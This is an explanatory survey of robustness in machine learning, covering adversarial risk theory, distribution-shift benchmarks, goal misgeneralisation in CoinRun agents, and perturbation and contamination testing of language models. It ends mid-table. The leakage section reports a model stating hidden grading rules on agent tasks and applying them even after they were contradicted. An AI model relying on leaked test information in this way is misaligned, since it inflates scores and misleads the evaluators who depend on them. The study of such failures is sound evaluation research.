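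Let p be uniform over the 2m points near which one particular hypothesis has no exceptions, so that hypothesis has a robust risk of 0. After m draws, the learner has seen at most half of these points. It can rule out hypotheses with exceptions near the points it has seen, but it has no information about the other points. If every choice of the 2m points is equally likely, the hypothesis it picks has an average robust risk of at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues combine such families for every m into a single class, for which no number of training points is enough.

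The difficulty arises because the learner must choose a hypothesis from the class. In the construction for a fixed m, the rule "always +1" has a robust risk of 0 but is not in the class. Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner that may return a rule from outside the class can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, although it sometimes needs a number of training points exponential in the VC dimension.

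### Smooth fits need many parameters

The size of a model can also limit its robustness. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest change in its output per unit change in its input. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a "law of robustness" for noisy labels. If a model with d features and P parameters fits m training points more closely than the noise should allow, then, up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

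$$\sqrt{\frac{md}{P}}$$

With as many parameters as training points, the constant is at least of order √d. Keeping it bounded takes about md parameters, which would be 154 million for CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. This is only a rough guide, because photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

Bubeck and Sellke assumed a limit on the size of the weights, and they found three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that, up to a logarithmic factor, the law holds without this limit for two-layer networks built from piecewise-linear units. In these networks, a smooth fit requires roughly one unit per training point. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, November 2026) extends the general law to data that concentrate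 less tightly around their average than Bubeck and Sellke assumed.

A large Lipschitz constant shows only that the function is steep somewhere, possibly far from any data point. It is also uninformative for classifiers, since multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any prediction. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the average distance from a newly drawn data point to the nearest point where the prediction changes. They prove that if even the best classifier in a finite class makes some errors, a classifier that fits the training set perfectly with about as many parameters as training points has a small average distance, of order 1/√d. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had both larger average distances and better test accuracy, so the two assessments improved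 together.

A smooth fit to noisy labels causes the opposite disagreement. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound for squared error. Suppose the noise in the labels has variance 0.25, the hypothesis fits every training label exactly, and its output changes by at most 0.2 within the perturbation radius. The perturbed training loss is then at most 0.2² = 0.04, but the risk is at least 0.25 because no hypothesis can predict the noise in new labels. The perturbed loss doesn't detect this noise because each altered copy keeps the label of the original point.

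### Is the conflict inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness may be fundamentally at odds. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) disagree, at least for standard image collections. They used the maximum norm to measure the distance between the closest images of different classes, with colour values from 0 to 1.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
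|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual radius r | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Distance between the closest two training images | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Distance between the closest test and training image | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. All the distances are more than 2r, and Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect and robust classifier is possible if the classes themselves are this far apart. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. If an image moves by up to r, its own class is at most r away, and every other class is more than r away because the classes are more than 2r apart. In the model by Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap, so the theorem doesn't apply.

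The proof requires knowledge of every possible member of each class, while the measurements cover only the images in the collections. Wide gaps between those images are weak evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on new ones. Fifty thousand images of random noise, labelled by coin tosses, would have gaps of about 0.9 between the classes, yet nobody could predict the label of a new image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. People recognise photographs despite faint noise, which is a better reason to expect that both are possible.

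Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, which fit altered training images far better than altered test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. On SVHN, it raised one robustly trained network's accuracy on unaltered images from 92.4% to 95.2%, while ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, even the most accurate robust network with dropout remained about seven points behind ordinary training.

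Varying the size of the training set should help to settle the matter, because a conflict caused by scarce data should fade as the set grows, while one that lies in the distribution should persist. The experimental results conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust training improved ordinary accuracy on small training sets, especially for MNIST, and reduced it on large ones. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. On MNIST they found no loss at any size, and they attribute the difference from the earlier result to a better starting point for training.

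More recent results suggest that much of the conflict is avoidable. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the best RobustBench entry is about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary network on the same list, though the two differ in more than their training. The entry is still 20 points less accurate under attack than on unaltered images, partly because some of the altered images mislead people too.

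### Robust to changes that matter

A hypothesis can also pass both assessments and still be wrong about altered points if the label rule is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. Their clearest example is the certified digit classifier, which kept the old label when people saw a new digit.

Their model of how it arises has two features. The sign of x₁ = ±0.5 is the true label, while x₂ = ±1 just happens to agree with the label in, say, 95% of the collected data. A classifier that uses only x₂ has a risk of about 5%. Changes of up to 0.99 can't reverse the sign of x₂, so the classifier's robust risk at that radius is also about 5% if altered points keep their labels. But a change of just over 0.5 can reverse the sign of x₁, and therefore the true label, without changing the classifier's prediction. MNIST has features like x₂. For example, the number of bright pixels helps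 identify an 8 in that dataset and hardly changes under small alterations, but it doesn't make a digit an 8.

Stronger robustness made this problem worse. An automated search altered 100 digits within a radius of 0.3, and people then gave 21 of them a different label. An ordinary network agreed with people on a third of those 21, while a network trained adversarially for that radius agreed on none. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary one.

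A better measure of distance can't entirely remove the problem. To do so, it would have to place every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. With that measure, anyone could classify every image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class, so finding the measure is as hard as solving the original task. With an imperfect measure, a small radius excludes harmless changes that the classifier should withstand, and a large one includes changes that should alter its prediction. On CIFAR-10, other researchers have reliably misled people with changes of 25/255, about three times the standard radius, and some defences are designed to withstand changes of 32/255.

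## Does either assessment hold when the source of the data changes?

A hospital that buys a tumour classifier will run it on tissue slides processed with its own laboratory's stains and scanners. If the training data came from other hospitals, the new slides are not draws from p. They are not slightly altered copies of training slides either, because they show different patients and differ from every training image in almost every pixel. A classifier can therefore do well on both an i.i.d. test set and a perturbation test but still fail at the new hospital.

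Researchers call a difference between the training distribution p and the distribution q of the data met in use a distribution shift. The main kinds differ in what changes:

- **Covariate shift:** some features become more or less common, but their relation to the label stays the same. For example, a market starts selling mostly soft papayas.
- **Label shift:** the labels occur in different proportions, but each class looks the same as before. For example, a bad season lowers the share of tasty papayas from a half to a fifth. A classifier that gets 95% of tasty papayas and 70% of bad ones right would drop from 82.5% to 75% accuracy.
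- **Concept shift:** the same features now go with a different label, as when a new variety of papaya is tasty while still green.

*OoD Bench* (2022) divides these changes differently, into diversity shift and correlation shift. Under diversity shift, the new data contain things missing from training, such as sketches when all the training images were photographs. Under correlation shift, a feature loses its usual connection with the label. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained mostly on images of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may label any animal on grass as a cow.

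Theory provides only a weak guarantee in these cases. Classical bounds, as Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, explain, have the form

$$\big|\text{accuracy}_p(h) - \text{accuracy}_q(h)\big| \le d(p,q)$$

Here d can be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of data points. The inequality holds because the points that h classifies correctly are one such set. If d is 0.3, a classifier with 95% accuracy under p has an accuracy between 65% and 100% under q. If a program could almost always tell which source a photograph came from, d would be close to 1 and the bound would allow any accuracy under q.

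### New test sets from the same source

Even a careful attempt to draw from p again can produce a shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, they selected 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original came from. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 Flickr images uploaded in a similar period to the originals and again paid online workers to judge whether each image showed its supposed class.

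Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| Shake-Shake | 97.1% | 93.0% | 6 → 5 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 → 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 → 24 |
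| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 → 30 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |

The increase in test error from the old test set S to the new one S′ has three possible components:

$$\underbrace{\text{error}_{S'} - \text{risk}_q}_{\text{sampling}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{risk}_q - \text{risk}_p}_{\text{shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{risk}_p - \text{error}_S}_{\text{overfitting to } S}$$

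Sampling error is too small to explain the result, since with 10,000 images it is at most about 1 point at 95% confidence. Each point gained on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. This is evidence against overfitting to the test set, which many people suspected because researchers had chosen models by their scores on the old images for almost ten years. Such overfitting should have made recent models gain less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

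They consider the shift the most likely cause, and a further experiment showed how easily one can arise. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set, all correctly labelled and drawn from the same pool of candidates. The versions differed in the average share of workers who had selected each image for its class. With a share of 93%, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower with 85% and 11.8 points lower with 73%. The main result uses the last version because its share was closest to that of the original images, which was 71%.

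Accuracy fell by almost 12 points on the new images, even though workers selected them about as often as the originals. Noise in the workers' votes may explain part of the drop. Only about ten workers judged each image, so an image that 60% of all workers would select still has a 17% chance of getting at least eight votes out of ten. If the pool contained more of these doubtful images than the original test set did, many of the chosen images would be harder than expected from their votes.

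A simple model explains why the networks keep their order. Each network has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all images in a test set are equally difficult and the new ones are harder by 0.45, a network's accuracy falls from Φ(s − τ) to Φ(s − τ − 0.45). This shift of 0.45 reproduces the new accuracy of all six networks in the table to within half a percentage point. Recht and colleagues derive a more general version in which difficulty varies between images. In that version, the old and new accuracies lie on a straight line after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a).

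They also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand worst-case perturbations. It fell almost exactly on the same line as the others, so its robustness gave it no advantage on the new images.

### The ImageNet-C benchmark

Collecting new data takes a lot of work, so many researchers alter existing test images instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The types include noise, blur, snow, fog, contrast changes and JPEG compression. The score is an average over the altered images, not a worst case.

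Some corruptions are harder than others. The benchmark therefore adds up a network's error rates E over the five severities s of each corruption c and divides by the sum for AlexNet, an influential early network:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean over the 15 types, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error.

| Network | Error on unaltered images | Mean corruption error |
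|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 |

ResNet-50 makes 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on unaltered images but only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones. VGG-19 beats ResNet-18 on unaltered images but loses to it on corrupted ones, so the corruptions can change a ranking that Recht's new photographs would probably not have changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions. Earlier work had found that training on one type of blur was not enough to handle others, so a good score after such training could reflect familiarity with these 15 types.

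### Synthetic and natural robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues examined whether models that are robust to such synthetic changes are also robust to natural shifts, meaning new, unmodified images. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The natural shifts included Recht's new test set, photographs of objects in unusual scenes, and neighbouring frames from videos.

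A more accurate model usually does better on shifted data too, so Taori and colleagues first removed this effect. They fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy after a shift from ordinary accuracy, using only models without special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

$$\rho(h) = \text{accuracy}_q(h) - \beta\big(\text{accuracy}_p(h)\big)$$

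Suppose one model scores 80% before the shift and 75% after it, while another scores 90% and 76%. If β predicts post-shift scores of 70% for the first and 78% for the second, the first model's effective robustness is +5 points and the second's is −2, even though the second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on Recht's new test set, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. Within these averages, brightness changes and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most other corruptions, but no synthetic measure predicted consistently.

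Adversarial training did help with neighbouring video frames, the natural shift that most resembles a small perturbation. When each video was scored by its worst result among nearby frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points above the prediction on the two video collections. But these models were less accurate to begin with, and their accuracy on the worst frames was 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design (ResNet-50).

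The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, though the gains were small. The best of these models reduced the fall in accuracy on Recht's images from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another, trained on 300 million images, had no effective robustness. Training on random subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so more draws from the same p don't seem to help beyond raising ordinary accuracy.

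The strong correlations that Deng and colleagues found between consistency and accuracy also hold on shifted images. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings and other renditions, the correlation between accuracy and consistency under colour removal was 0.94. This doesn't contradict Taori and colleagues, because Deng and colleagues measured consistency on the shifted images themselves and didn't remove the effect of ordinary accuracy.

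*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten methods that predict accuracy after a shift. Many rank models well on synthetic corruptions but become less effective as shifts in image style grow more complex. Background shifts were an exception, and almost all the methods did well on a collection that covers six kinds of background. A method that works on ImageNet-C may therefore fail on the data a user has.

### Accuracy on the line

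Miller and colleagues extended the comparison of old and new accuracy to more than 3,000 models and many more shifts. The table gives R², the share of the variation in probit-transformed accuracy after the shift that a straight line explains:

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a re-collected test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to Recht's new test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with fog | 0.990 |
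| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, other models | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Old methods such as nearest neighbours fall on the same lines as neural networks. On CIFAR-10, longer training or more training data moves a model along the line but not above it. Where such a line exists, an ordinary i.i.d. test is a good way to choose a model for use after the shift. The test doesn't give the model's accuracy after the shift, because finding the line requires labelled data from q.

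Miller and colleagues offer a model of why lines occur. The label y is +1 or −1, and the features are normally distributed around yμ with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and β is now just a number, and changes σ to γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

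$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_p) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

The first term is a straight line, and the second is the deviation from it. When there are many features, a random Δ is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ. With 10,000 features, α = γ = 1 and β = 2σ, the second term is typically about 0.02, so a classifier's accuracy of 97.7% hardly changes. But an adversary who knows θ can choose Δ to point in the opposite direction, which makes the second term −2 and reduces accuracy to 50%. A natural shift and an attack of the same size can therefore have very different effects, which may be why robustness to attacks predicts so little about performance on new photographs.

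The same theory predicts a linear relationship when the shift rescales all the variation in the data equally, but not when it adds noise of the same strength in every direction. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by matching the covariance of the noise to that of the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

Tumour classification was a more worrying exception. Models with 95% accuracy before the shift scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on tissue slides from a new hospital. Their i.i.d. test scores would have been almost no use to a buyer at that hospital choosing between them.

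### Where the line breaks

The line can also slope downwards. Teney, Lin and colleagues found that on several real data sets, models with higher accuracy before the shift had lower accuracy after it. A toy experiment in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how this happens. Shape predicts the label about 85% of the time under all conditions. Colour agrees with the label with probability p_c in training and 1 − p_c after the shift. As p_c rose to 0.98, ERM's training accuracy approached 99%, while its accuracy after the shift fell to 14%. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% both in training and after the shift.

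Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled data and nuisance features, which carry no information about the label, can also be enough to produce a downward slope. Intuitively, a model can memorise wrong labels by giving weight to nuisance features, which may do little harm until a shift changes those features.

Most benchmarks show an upward line, which is surprising if shortcuts are so harmful. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the problem lies in the benchmarks. If the new photographs also show cows on grass, a model that relies on grass does well both before and after the shift. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on such features, and under these conditions the line disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited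 still show the line. A score on one of these benchmarks can still measure performance under the shift it contains, but a good score is weak evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found downward slopes inside benchmarks that slope upwards overall. They trained up to 4,200 models per data set and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. An optimisation procedure then searched for a subset on which accuracy before and after the shift had the lowest possible correlation. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

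| Data set | Shifted examples | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

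For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on all the images and −0.60 on the subset, which contains about three quarters of them. The two trends can be opposite if accuracy changes more on the remaining quarter. Suppose that one model is 75% accurate on the subset and 20% accurate on the rest, while a better model is 70% accurate on the subset and 80% accurate on the rest. Overall accuracy is then 62% for the first model and 72% for the better one.

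A search for negative correlations might find them by chance, so the researchers checked each subset on models that weren't used in the search. The negative correlations held, though less strongly, even when those models came from different families of networks. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they use new models on the same images, so they don't show how often a hospital would receive patients like those in the subsets.

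A result on one shifted test set may also not carry over to another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes controlling for language models' accuracy on unshifted data when measuring whether results carry over, because better models tend to score higher on every test set.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the far left of each level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether trained agents can handle new levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's choice of moves to earn more reward. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin.

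"Go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" are equally successful on every level of this kind, so they have the same risk under p. Testing an agent on more levels from p therefore can't reveal which rule it has learned. Slightly changing the pixels can't either, because the coin stays where it is.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent after a shift but acts as if it had a different objective.

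The score alone can be misleading here. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the agent's path.

More varied training largely solves the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

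An i.i.d. test can also distinguish the two rules once p includes such levels, but not easily. If 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin and an agent that always runs right misses 45% of those coins, it fails on 0.9% of all levels. Even if the agent makes no other mistakes, the test needs about 330 fresh levels for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

Moving the coin reveals the difference in one short experiment, but the evaluator first has to suspect that position matters. Many other features could matter, and testing each one requires a different change. For example, the coin also stood next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to run towards walls. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right" over that explanation.

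In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, and the training reward did not distinguish between them.

A similar ambiguity affects reward models that score answers about images. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that these models can learn shortcuts that use only the text, which work well in i.i.d. tests but fail on data from other sources. The paper diagnoses this by removing the images and checking how well the model still does, but this test makes sense only if someone already suspects that the model is relying on the text.

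## How do the two assessments apply to language models?

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text but judge them on fairly small sets of questions. A model's score on such a benchmark estimates its risk if the questions are independent draws from some population of questions and the model has never seen them. Benchmark authors rarely draw questions at random, and outsiders usually can't check what a model has seen.

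If test questions leak into the training data, the error rate on them is a training error. Rewording an unseen question helps to estimate the robust risk, but rewording a leaked one perturbs a training point. An evaluator who doesn't know what is in the training data can't tell the two cases apart.

### Leaked test questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. If the model then wrote out another test question in full, with its reference answer, they counted that question as leaked.

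One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, recited most of several test sets. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The adjusted score is a penalty, though, and doesn't estimate what a model would have scored without the leak. The last column of this table, calculated from the published scores, gives ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it did not recite:

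| Benchmark | Leaked | Score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on these other questions. It may have been able to solve many of the leaked questions without having seen them, or the search may have missed other leaks, because a model can learn from a question without reciting it.

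Leaks can also come from an ordinary split of the data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the logic test questions came from the same pool as some of the training data, and 175 of the 450 questions shared a run of 13 words with that training data. Removing them changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

Indirect signs of memorisation need a control. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to distinguish the original wording of 200 published descriptions from altered versions. The model ranked the original as most probable for 47.2% of them, which is above chance, but the figure for matched control items was also 47.2%. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that twelve models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on medical questions they could reconstruct than on others, and that the gap was 14.5 points without answer choices. Some of that gap may arise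 because standard textbook questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer.

The evidence is more specific when a model's output includes information found only in the hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated apparent hidden grading rules while solving 9 of 63 agent tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In an earlier audit, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict such a rule, and the model kept applying the old rule. This was a perturbation test with a changed label, which a model relying on the file would have passed.

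### Few-shot examples as training points

A few-shot prompt contains solved examples followed by a new question, so the examples resemble a small training set. Take the prompt "1 → 1, 3 → 2, 5 → ?". A model that continues the straight line answers 3. If someone changes the second example to 3 → 3, the same model answers 5. That edit changes the training set, while replacing the 5 in the question with another number changes the features of the point to be predicted.

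However, the model doesn't perform ERM. Its weights stay fixed, and nothing requires its answers to agree with the examples, so guarantees for ERM don't apply. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that the order of the examples can also matter, whereas ERM ignores the order of its training points.

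I.i.d. evaluation still works for language models. Once an evaluator fixes the prompt, the model and prompt together form a single hypothesis, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to its error on fresh questions. If the evaluator tries 20 prompts on the test questions and reports the best result, the margin of error has to hold for all 20 hypotheses at once.

### Making and labelling the variants

A small image perturbation usually leaves the label alone. With text, changing one word can change the answer, so each kind of alteration needs its own label rule:

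| Alteration | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Typos or formatting | misspelled words, quotation marks around the question | original answer |
| Paraphrase | same facts in other words | original answer |
| New story, same calculation | a spreading plague becomes a spreading rumour | original answer |
| New names and numbers | "4 pens and 3 boxes of 5" becomes "8 cups and 2 boxes of 6" | recalculated: 19 becomes 20 |
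| New requirement | a program must now use lowercase filenames | new solution and tests |
| Correct option removed | "None of These" replaces it | "None of These" |
| Question made unanswerable | a necessary number is missing | refusal, or a request for the number |

GSM-Symbolic is a well-known set of altered GSM8K problems with recalculated answers. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) describes how a program creates the problems by filling fixed templates with new names and quantities. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) use the "None of These" option and put typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words.

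Researchers usually check whether an edit preserves the answer by showing both versions to people or to another language model. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether the altered question still contained everything needed to reach the original answer. It found five failures among 2,400 pairs with the riskiest kinds of edit. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) instead asked a model whether the two texts had the same meaning, and it said yes for only 74% of word-level edits. Tran's question is stricter but not necessarily better here, since an edit can change a question's tone without affecting its answer.

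### Early results and *Brittlebench*

In GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found that adding a single clause to a problem that seemed relevant but wasn't could cut accuracy by up to 65%. The same year, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K. GSM1k replaces the test points instead of altering them, so it is a form of i.i.d. evaluation. Golsefid cites it as evidence that memorisation explains part of the fall in accuracy on altered benchmarks.

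*Brittlebench* applies a wider range of edits to newer models. Romanou and colleagues ran two commercial models and six open ones on six multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the average accuracies of five of them without examples in the prompt, followed by the lowest average after any one edit of each kind:

| Model | Unaltered | Typos, spacing and word edits | Padding around the question | Paraphrase |
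|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 72.2% | 76.8% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% | 73.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 59.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 34.1% | 21.9% | 45.3% |

Padding means adding five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the text. It did the most damage to Llama 3.1-8B, and quotation marks were the most harmful kind.

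Adding solved examples to the prompt did not reliably help. With quotation marks, Qwen3-8B fell from 78.5% to 62.0% without examples and from 76.7% to 49.4% with them. Llama 3.3-70B lost less with examples (4.2 points instead of 6.7). Llama 3.1-8B fell from 33.1% to 10.7% with examples. This is well below chance, so many of its failures were probably missing or unreadable answers, as the scorer accepts only an option letter inside a particular tag.

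A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Such a change is often minor, because two nearly equal models can swap places by chance, as they did when researchers removed a few votes from Chatbot Arena. In a ranking of six, one swap of neighbours gives a rank correlation of 0.94. For typos, the average correlation was 0.95 when the prompt contained examples, which is equivalent to about one such swap, and 0.82 when it did not. Padding with quotation marks reordered the models much more, with average correlations of 0.74 with examples and 0.67 without.

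Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of the scores into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. A question that a model answers correctly in every version adds nothing to the variance between versions, and one that it answers correctly in half of them adds 0.25. Variance between versions made up about half of the total for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Because each version was run only once, this variance also includes any random variation between runs.

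### Changed stories and graded perturbations

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, rewrote the stories in mathematics problems while keeping the numbers and the answer. They applied this to GSM8K, to GSM-Symbolic, and to GSM-Plus, an older collection with eight kinds of alteration. People checked all the resulting problems: 685 from GSM8K, 2,525 from GSM-Symbolic and 1,436 from GSM-Plus. Twelve models answered each problem at least five times, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which gives 14 settings. The table shows the average loss in percentage points compared with the original GSM8K:

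| Test set | Reasoning models (6 settings) | Other models (8 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K with new stories | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| GSM-Plus | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| GSM-Symbolic with new stories | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| GSM-Plus with new stories | 13.4 | 13.7 |

Changing only the names and numbers had little effect on these models. Reasoning models had only a small advantage, and did worse than the others on one of the sets. Singh and colleagues ran two models at both minimal and medium reasoning effort, which allows a cleaner comparison. On the GSM-Plus problems with new stories, more reasoning reduced GPT-5's drop from 12.9 to 9.1 points but left GPT-5.1's almost unchanged (18.5 and 18.4).

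Golsefid's August 2026 study varies the strength of the alterations. It expands 100 GSM8K problems into 4,473 tests, with seven kinds of alteration at up to five levels. Between the unaltered problems and the highest level, accuracy fell from 98% to 65% for o4-mini, 94% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 89% to 41% for GPT-4o mini, and 72% to 41% for Phi-4-mini.

Much of this fall comes from a different label rule at the highest level. That level includes questions with impossible premises, which the model should refuse to answer, and the three commercial models recognised only 7% to 8% of them. When the edits changed only the wording, spelling or layout, o4-mini still scored at least 96% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at least 91%, on a measure that gives larger edits more weight. The result at the highest level therefore depends on both ignoring irrelevant changes and detecting relevant ones. Tramèr and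 colleagues' digit classifier failed to detect a relevant change when it kept the old label for a digit that had become a different one.

### Newer models

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models as agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools. It took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon, and altered each task in 12 ways by removing, adding or falsifying information. The original goal remained achievable, although an agent sometimes had to ask for a missing fact.

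| Model | APEX-Agents: unaltered → altered | Toolathlon: unaltered → altered |
|---|---|---|
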